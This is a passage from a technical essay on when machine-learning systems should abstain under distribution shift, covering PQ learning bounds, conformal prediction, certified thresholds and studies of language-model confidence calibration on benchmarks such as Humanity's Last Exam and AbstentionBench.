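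Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves an error of order d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.1%, compared with 3.2% for √(d/n). With constants and logarithms included, Rejectron's guarantee for a given batch is weaker, at about 17% each for errors and needless rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can improve on the square root in general, so halving the guaranteed rate takes about four times as much data.

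They also ran an experiment on why the unlabelled new examples are necessary. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters and tested them on batches in which half the pictures were familiar. In one batch, the other half were capitals. In another, the other half were thousands of near-copies of one misclassified picture of each letter, with a single pixel slightly changed in each copy. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain as it learns the task, had an error rate of 0.81% on the batch with capitals and 76.78% on the batch with near-copies.

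A near-copy looks ordinary on its own, so the presence of thousands of them can be detected only by examining the batch as a whole. A simplified version of the new method, which trained a second classifier to distinguish the new batch from the training pictures, handled both batches well with a suitable threshold. This works for a content moderator who can check a day's pictures together, but a car has to respond to the first night-time picture before the rest arrive.

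### A limit on the total cost

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, replaced the separate limits on errors and rejections with a single cost, as in Chow's rule. An error again costs 1, and α is the cost of an abstention. Their algorithm's expected loss per new example is at most

α × TV(P, Q) + 2d lg(3n)/n

Here n is both the number of labelled training examples and the number of unlabelled new ones, d is the VC dimension, and lg is the logarithm to base 2. The first term is the loss from abstaining where the old and new data do not overlap. The second is the loss from learning from a finite number of examples, which would remain without any shift.

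Suppose α = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000. The second term is 20 × 14.9/10,000, or about 0.03.

| Distance between old and new data | Cost of the shift | Cost of learning | Bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A system that abstains on everything has a loss of exactly 0.10. The bound is clearly better than that at a distance of 0.3, about equal at 0.7, and worse at 1. So for data completely unlike the training data, the theorem guarantees no more than a system could achieve by abstaining on everything.

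The algorithm considers every rule in the class that fits all the training labels. It chooses its abstentions to minimize the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss it could incur if one of these rules were the true one. The true rule is among them, so the actual loss cannot exceed this worst case.

The algorithm could abstain only on the excess of the new data over the old, for a penalty of about α × TV(P, Q). It does not know where that excess is, but its worst-case loss is no higher than that choice would give. Kalai and Kanade point out that a simpler approach, abstaining whenever two of the surviving rules disagree, can mean abstaining on every input even without a shift.

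They also proved a tighter bound for inputs that are rare in training but not absent. Suppose night pictures make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the new data. The distance is again 0.3, but no picture is more than four times as common as before. The system can therefore answer everywhere, with an error bound four times the usual one. With 10,000 examples this bound is 0.12, worse than the 0.06 above. With 100,000 examples it is 0.015, compared with 0.034 from the original formula. More data of the old kind helps with conditions that are rare in it, but not with conditions that never appear in it.

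### What the guarantees assume

Both theorems assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. They cover covariate shift, however extreme, but not concept shift, such as the earlier example of a road sign with a new legal meaning.

The true rule must also belong to a known class with a limited VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both the old and the new data, no method can guarantee that the error rate on new data and the rejection rate on familiar data are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%. A large neural network can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so its VC dimension is usually greater than n, which makes the second term of Kalai and Kanade's bound greater than 1.

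The total variation distance counts every difference between the old and new inputs, whether or not it affects the answer. If a new hospital scanner makes every image slightly brighter, the old and new distributions may barely overlap, which would put the distance close to 1 even if the classifier labels every image correctly. The bound is a worst case, so the algorithm may still do well on such images. But it guarantees little under the ordinary kinds of covariate shift in images, where robustness and abstention conflict most directly.

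Computation is a further obstacle. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) explains that earlier PQ algorithms relied on subroutines that are impractically slow even for rules as simple as a flat boundary between two classes. The paper's own algorithms are much faster in high dimensions, but they require the training inputs to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve. The paper also studies a system that may abstain on an entire batch if it detects a shift. Earlier versions of this system could reject a batch because of a tiny change, but the paper's version tolerates a moderate change.

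Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where engineers could collect better data. Their example is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and is much less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because its makers trained it mostly on light-skinned ones. A selective version might make fewer mistakes by refusing to classify dark-skinned people, but the refusals could also harm them. In this case, they prefer a more diverse training set to abstention.

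### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of cases a system answers.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Engineers test it on 99 past patients who were not in the training data. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, the system reports each new prediction as a range with a margin of 3 days on either side. If a new patient comes from the same population, the error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and therefore at most 3 days. For n past cases and a target miss rate m, the margin is the ⌈(1 − m)(n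 + 1)⌉-th smallest error.

This works for any model, though a bad one will give wide ranges. It depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely, which no longer holds when the distribution shifts.

For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels, and engineers can have the system answer only when the set contains exactly one label. But the guaranteed hit rate applies to all the sets together. Suppose the guaranteed rate is 90% and the method produces 100 sets. Fifty contain a single label, which is wrong in 10 cases, and the other 50 contain several labels, including the right one. The overall hit rate is 90%, but 20% of the system's answers are wrong.

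In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) used 1,503 recordings of the noise made by aircraft wing sections to measure the effect of a shift. Their prediction ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On average, they did so 90.2% of the time on familiar data, but 82.2% of the time when the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and airflow conditions.

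Their remedy is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new data. If P and Q are again the old and new distributions of inputs, each past error gets the weight

w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

With the true weights, the average hit rate under shift rose to 90.8%. Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires new inputs but not their answers. With estimated weights, the hit rate was 91.0%.

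Reweighting reduces the amount of information the past cases provide. If night-time cases are 100 of 1,000 past cases but half of the new ones, each night case gets a weight of 5 and each day case about 0.56. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted cases provide only as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

The method also gives the new input a weight, which it attaches to an infinitely large error. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90% range becomes infinite, which amounts to abstaining. The guarantee does not apply if an input could never have occurred in the old data, because the ratio w(x) is then undefined. *KMM-CP* (2026), a method meant for practical use, builds on a theorem with the same limitation. So reweighting can correct only for conditions that could have occurred in the old data, even if rarely.

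### When the shift is unknown

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much of the hit rate survives an unknown shift. They fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight than old ones. If the cases are independent and tᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of past case i and that of the new case, the loss of hit rate is at most

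Σᵢ wᵢ(2tᵢ − tᵢ²) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

Suppose 900 old cases are at a distance of 0.3 and 100 recent ones at a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the loss is at most 46 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 44%. If the old cases get zero weight, the loss is at most 4 points and the guarantee is 86%.

This result also covers changes in the correct answers. It can be stated in terms of the model's errors instead of the full data, so a change in features the model ignores doesn't weaken it. That avoids the scanner problem, provided the classifier is robust to brightness. But someone has to know that the distances are small, and they can't learn this from unlabelled data if the correct answers may have changed.

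For arbitrary and unknown shifts, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, only a weaker promise is available, about the average over a long stream of cases. It comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method learns the correct answer after each prediction and adjusts the range for the next one:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + γ(m − errₜ)

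Here m is the target miss rate, mₜ is the setting used to compute the range at step t, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With m = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss, which is a miss rate of 10%.

The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data because the range becomes infinite once the setting falls below zero, and an infinite range always contains the true value. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed ranges failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adjusted ranges stayed close to the target.

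The average miss rate can take a long time to settle near the target. With these settings, the miss rate over T predictions is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target, so it could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 predictions and about 12% after 10,000. A system whose setting starts at 0.1 could miss 23 times in a row before its range becomes infinite, and more than 200 times in a row if a long easy period has raised the setting close to 1. A forecaster who makes many small bets may accept this, but the guarantee gives little protection when one early mistake is irreversible.

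### Certified thresholds for language models

Several recent methods for language models certify the selective risk directly. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a set of answers already marked right or wrong. For each possible threshold, their method counts the errors among the accepted answers, adds a margin for chance, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose total is within the target. The simpler of their two margins is

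√(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of accepted answers, K is the number of thresholds tried, and δ is the permitted chance that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 accepted answers, 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.1 points. A threshold can therefore be certified for a 10% error rate only if at most 48 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. The guarantee concerns the right quantity, but it again assumes that the marked answers and future ones are exchangeable.

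Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested what happens when they are not. They had small Qwen3 models choose among listed options, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a bank customer's message. They set thresholds using familiar data and two shifted datasets, then tested those thresholds on nine other shifted datasets with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. The table shows results for a target error rate of 10%.

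| Rule for answering | 0.6 billion parameters: tests over target | Cases answered | 4 billion parameters: tests over target | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on the top probability | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Certified threshold on a learned score | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Conformal set contains one option | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |

The learned score combined the top option's probability with other information, including its lead over the second option and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the top probability alone does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. With the same certification procedure, the learned score kept more tests within the target, but no score restored the guarantee, and they acknowledge that none could for unseen shifts.

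With thresholds certified for a stricter target of 5% error using familiar data alone, nearly every run abstained on all or almost all of the shifted cases. On two of the datasets, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, so no useful threshold existed there.

### Calibration in many places at once

All these methods adjust when a system answers, or how wide its answers are, after training. Another approach is to train a model whose probabilities stay accurate in new settings. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a classifier that gives some patients a 90% probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the combined data. But the difference between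 the hospitals suggests that it relies on a feature whose link to illness varies between them, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

Their condition is calibration in every training domain separately. For every confidence level p and every domain e,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, domain e) = p

If this holds, the hospital provides no further information about the patient's illness once the score is known. This is a standard definition of an invariant predictor, one whose output has the same relation to the answer in every domain. Wald and colleagues studied a simple setting, a linear classifier whose features follow bell curves. They proved that such a classifier must ignore unstable features altogether if it is calibrated across more than twice as many domains as there are unstable features. With 20 unstable features, engineers would need data from at least 41 sufficiently varied hospitals.

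The effect also appeared with neural networks. Wald and colleagues added a penalty for miscalibration in any training domain and measured accuracy in new domains. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8% on tissue slides from an unseen hospital, and from 32.6% to 44.2% on satellite images from the worst unseen region. They regard the theory as motivation rather than a full justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

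Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, found a related connection in survey statistics, where researchers often have data from one population and want to estimate an average in another. The usual approach reweights the data separately for each target population. Kim and colleagues instead fit one predictor that can serve many targets. They used multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated both overall and within each of a large collection of overlapping groups.

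Suppose a predictor overestimates an illness by 5 percentage points among the young, who are 80% of the original population, and underestimates it by 20 points among the old. The errors cancel to zero overall. In a population that is half old, they leave an underestimate of 7.5 points. A predictor that is correct on average within both groups remains correct for any mixture of them. More generally, if Y is the true outcome and w = Q/P as before, then under covariate shift

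average of Y − f(X) in the new population = average of w(X)(Y − f(X)) in the old one

A predictor is therefore unbiased for every new population whose weights w can be built from the groups on which it is calibrated. Kim and colleagues found that this single predictor was competitive with reweighting separately for each target population. But the guarantee of unbiasedness applies to averages over a population, so it does not show which individual predictions are wrong, and it cannot cover a group that is missing from the original data.

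In both results, confidence scores that stay calibrated under a shift are a form of robustness. This requires labelled data from varied places or groups, and the model has to stop relying on unstable features, which would also make it more accurate in new places. A predictor can still be calibrated in every hospital and, like Model A in the earlier example, be useless for deciding when to abstain.

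Wald and colleagues also got part of the benefit without retraining the network. They recalibrated only its output, choosing the adjustment that worked best in the worst training domain. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points on both the tissue slides and the satellite images, compared with 9.1 and 11.5 points for training with the penalty. The adjustment took little computation, but it still required labelled examples from several hospitals or regions.

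## Language models' confidence on hard and novel problems

Engineers who train an image classifier can usually list its training images, so they can tell that images from a new scanner or an unseen class fall outside the training data. A large language model learns from much of the public internet, and outsiders can rarely inspect the text it was trained on, so it is often unclear whether a question falls outside the training distribution.

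### New, hard and unsolved problems

A problem is new to a model if the training text contained neither the problem nor a close variant. It is hard if the model usually gets it wrong, and unsolved if nobody has found the answer. The sum of two random ten-digit numbers is almost certainly new, but easy for a current model. A model may well get a minor official's birthplace wrong even if one web page in the training text gave it. Even unsolved problems are not always too hard for models. In 2026, models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and a system that abstained on everything new would have withheld those solutions.

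The difference between covariate and semantic shift also matters less for language models. An image classifier without a "bicycle" label cannot classify a bicycle correctly, but a language model can write almost any answer. A better model could therefore answer most unfamiliar questions correctly, so making the model more robust is an alternative to having it abstain.

One kind of distribution shift is easy to define even when a model's training data is unknown. Many confidence scores depend on a threshold, a temperature or a small added predictor that engineers fit to a known set of questions. They can then test the score on questions of a different kind.

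### Reading confidence from a language model

The most direct confidence score is the probability a language model assigns to its answer. The model gives every possible next token a probability, so if the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, that letter's probability can serve as the confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

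Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model answers in its own words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but divide the probability among them. One sentence may therefore have a low probability only because the answer can be phrased in many ways.

Kadavath and colleagues gave a model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They call the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration, and also showing the model five of its own sampled answers made P(True) more accurate on short questions. The models were less accurate at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

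Another score, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts success before the model has answered. The researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share that were right. They then tested it on other tasks. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it usually gets wrong.

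| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The four training tasks were those in the first four rows, so the school maths problems were unfamiliar in both cases. On arithmetic, the predictor trained only on trivia ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were far off, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have corresponded to a different accuracy. On the last-word task, it gave low scores to almost everything. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have had.

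Training on more tasks improved the predictions for school maths, just as training on questions from another domain had helped Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, but it turned underconfidence on those problems into overconfidence. It is unclear how much of P(IK) is self-knowledge, because the predictor might learn only which questions are hard for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly capable models trained on different text, each predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's.

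Users of a chat service can ask a model for its confidence as a percentage without access to its internals. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) cites several studies in which the number's reliability depended strongly on how the researchers worded the request and extracted the reply.

The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement. Suppose seven of ten answers mean "Paris", two mean "Lyon" and one means "Rome". The confidence in "Paris" is 70%, however each answer was phrased. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers, applies the usual entropy formula to the same groups:

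H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. In this example, the entropy is 1.16 bits. If the three other answers had all been different from one another, the entropy would have been 1.36 bits, but the confidence in "Paris" would still have been 70%. Both scores require running the model many times for each question, and neither can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

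### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

A base model has only learned to predict text; its developers have not yet turned it into an assistant. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. When base models answered directly, the share of answers in the largest group was well calibrated on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

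This is surprising because the training objective concerns tokens, not meanings. For each piece of training text, it penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that text. Suppose that on some set of questions, the model gives 70% of its probability to answers with one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, the average penalty is

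−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty.

The remaining steps are partly conjecture. The researchers assume that training will make any improvement the model can easily learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning, though it doesn't need to identify the right answer. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers to school maths problems. Models whose answers the add-on predicted well were also better calibrated.

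The explanation applies only to questions like those in the training text, because training cannot correct the model's confidence on kinds of questions it never included. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If people often repeat a false answer online, a model that imitates them may give it repeatedly.

### What reinforcement learning and reasoning change

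Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of penalising unlikely text. This changes the best way to handle uncertainty. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. Under the text-prediction penalty, the model does best to give A a probability of 70%. If it instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, then answering A a share s of the time earns on average

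0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

The reward is highest when s is 1. The model then answers A every time, so its samples agree completely, but it is right only 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many assistant models were overconfident in this way. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a third, trained further to favour the preferred response from pairs of responses, was much worse. This suggests that the poor calibration comes from the training objective rather than the conversational format.

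Some of this miscalibration may be correctable. Kadavath and colleagues found that an early assistant model's token probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that token probabilities were severely distorted in newer models. Many assistant models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question, so the probability of the chosen option barely differed from one question to the next. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, the results varied by developer. The probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed in the same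 way, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out and were calibrated about as well as the base models' or better. Post-training therefore does not always distort token probabilities, though the researchers could not establish which part of it makes the difference.

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupts calibration. A model that has to work through a calculation usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts, so the mechanism that calibrates base models no longer applies. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it, so the models were underconfident. Assistant models that reasoned were also underconfident on school maths, but overconfident on competition-level problems.

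Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agreement on the final answer, which was the only one of four methods they judged well calibrated. They evaluated 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions, all from assistant and reasoning models. The assistant models' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, while the reasoning models' stated confidence tracked accuracy slightly better.

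Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups measured calibration. Müller and colleagues' main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always only 60% of the stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues also had models judge each option separately. With four options, three of the four judgements were about wrong answers, some of which may have been easy to reject. Their results are good evidence that agreement helps predict correctness even after long reasoning, but weaker evidence that 90% agreement means a 90% chance of being right.

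### An accuracy signal that the stated number misses

A model's internal state may predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict how often a model would answer correctly, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weighted sum had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

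Miao and Ungar fitted a second weighted sum to predict the confidence that the model stated when asked. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible lists. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between these two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a useful estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when it states a percentage.

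The geometry alone does not quite prove this. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and two weighted sums at right angles can still rise and fall together if the numbers they combine are correlated. For prompts that asked only for confidence, the similarity reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar instead defined the directions by comparing average activity at high and low confidence, and at high and low accuracy. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Doing both together seems to make these models' confidence ratings worse.

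A stronger reason to accept the conclusion is that a model's internal estimate of its accuracy could be used to improve its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar built a system that reads this estimate and shifts the model's internal activity until its stated confidence matches, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The direction in that activity that controls stated confidence also carried over from mathematics to trivia and general knowledge. But the accuracy estimate would have to carry over too before this method could substitute for robustness, and fitting the estimate requires answers already marked right or wrong.

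### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Psychologists have long found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study with preregistered main analyses, found the same effect in 11 language models. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They solved 58.6% of logic problems from a law school admission test and were overconfident on them. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

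These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, which varies only the difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official US life tables.

| Margin around the guess | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
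|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to this pattern, in which confidence changes too little with difficulty. The effect can occur without any wish to appear competent. As with corrupted images, a confidence threshold chosen on easy questions will therefore let through more errors than intended when the questions get harder.

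The five reasoning models in the study did much better on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. The chat models gave multiples of five in 91% of their answers.

However, LifeEval is an easy test of self-knowledge. The difficulty is apparent from the question, and the uncertainty is aleatoric, since nobody can predict exactly when a stranger will die. A model that has learned the life tables can calculate the right confidence without detecting any gap in its own knowledge. On an unfamiliar scientific question, a model often lacks the information it would need to recognize that the question is hard.

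### Fewer errors or better self-knowledge

More capable models often have lower calibration errors, but this may be only because they make fewer mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, illustrate the problem with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, then

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models state 95% confidence in every answer. One is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0.35 and a Brier score of 0.363. The other is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.183. The second looks much better calibrated, but neither model's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong.

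The same pattern appears with real models. Across 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy between two models had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in their ECE. Yang and colleagues therefore tried three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- They compared the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.
- They gave different weights to one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matched the other's. To bring a model from 80% to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.75 and each wrong answer as 2.
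- They had both models rate the same pool of proposed answers.

These controls often reversed the ranking. The model that had looked better calibrated came out worse in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, depending on the test, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without extended reasoning.

Such a reversal does not prove that the more accurate model has worse self-knowledge. Suppose one model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, and another states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But if we reweight the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60%, its ECE becomes 0.2, while the other's stays at zero. The method penalises the first model for confidence that matched its original, higher accuracy. AUROC is a better measure for filtering out errors, and this reweighting does not change it.

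LifeEval avoids most of the difficulty because the two groups of models had almost the same accuracy, 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. The 1.4-point difference in accuracy cannot explain an 11-point difference in ECE, so the reasoning models were better calibrated on this task. Yang and colleagues' results show why this may not be true of other tasks.

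### Expert questions

*Humanity's Last Exam*, from Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 2,500 difficult questions that specialists wrote on dozens of subjects. Models answer each question and state their confidence as a percentage. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the exam appeared in early 2025, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%.

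The table combines the exam's leaderboard with model names from two versions of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, one from 2025 and one from May 2026. The last column is 100% minus the accuracy, which is approximately the error of a model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
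| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Leaderboard's top scorer, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration error fell by 21 points and accuracy rose by 25. The older model's calibration error is 92% of what it would be if the model were certain of every answer, and the newer model's is 95%. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, the figures are 67% and 68%. In both families, calibration error seems to have fallen because the newer models answer more questions correctly, with little sign that they are better at judging whether their answers are right.

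Another model on the leaderboard was right 46.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had a calibration error of 20%, compared with Gemini's 51%. Its stated confidence must have been much lower on average, and so closer to its actual accuracy. As with Model A in the earlier example, this does not show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The exam may also exaggerate overconfidence. Its makers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than guessing. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. If an examiner keeps only those 20, the model will score zero on them despite its 80% confidence. Newer models were not used to select the questions, so the selection should distort their scores less. This may explain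 some of the fall in calibration errors since 2025.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that confidently gives the right answer then counts as confidently wrong. According to the February 2026 version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding.

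The newest models make far fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 80.2% of a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. At that accuracy, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only about 20%. So a low calibration error on this exam will soon be very weak evidence that a model can recognise its mistakes.

### Problems without an answer key

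Calibration is harder to test on research problems than on exam questions, because unsolved problems have no answer key and solutions arrive one at a time. Mathematics exam questions usually ask for a number or a short expression, so good calibration on them does not show how often a model would flag a failed proof.

Agreement among samples is also of little use for proofs. If a user asks for a proof of a statement, every attempt is likely to conclude that the statement is true, even if each contains a different mistake. The proof's validity depends on whether each step follows from the previous ones, and a model that overlooked a gap while writing the proof may overlook it again when asked for P(True).

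Mathematicians can check a model's proof without relying on its confidence. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer program can check every step and reject any proof that contains an error, however confident the model is and however often it fails. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Doctors have no such program for checking a model's diagnosis, and may learn that a confident answer was wrong only after acting on it.

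## When language models decline to answer

A language model usually has no separate code that withholds doubtful answers. The action premise can therefore fail even when the signal is good, because the model may still give a wrong answer that its internal signal marked as doubtful.

### Questions with no answer

The cleanest test uses questions that nobody could answer as asked, because abstaining is then right however much the model knows. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the question leaves out the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, mixed with answerable ones, and tested 20 models. The unanswerable questions are of six kinds:

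- *Unknown answer*: nobody has established the answer.
- *False premise*: the question assumes something untrue.
- *Stale information*: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- *Subjective*: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- *Missing context*: the problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it.
- *Unclear intent*: the wording leaves open what the user wants to know.

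The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This share ranged from nearly all in a set of well-known open questions to almost none in a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining either, and they tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

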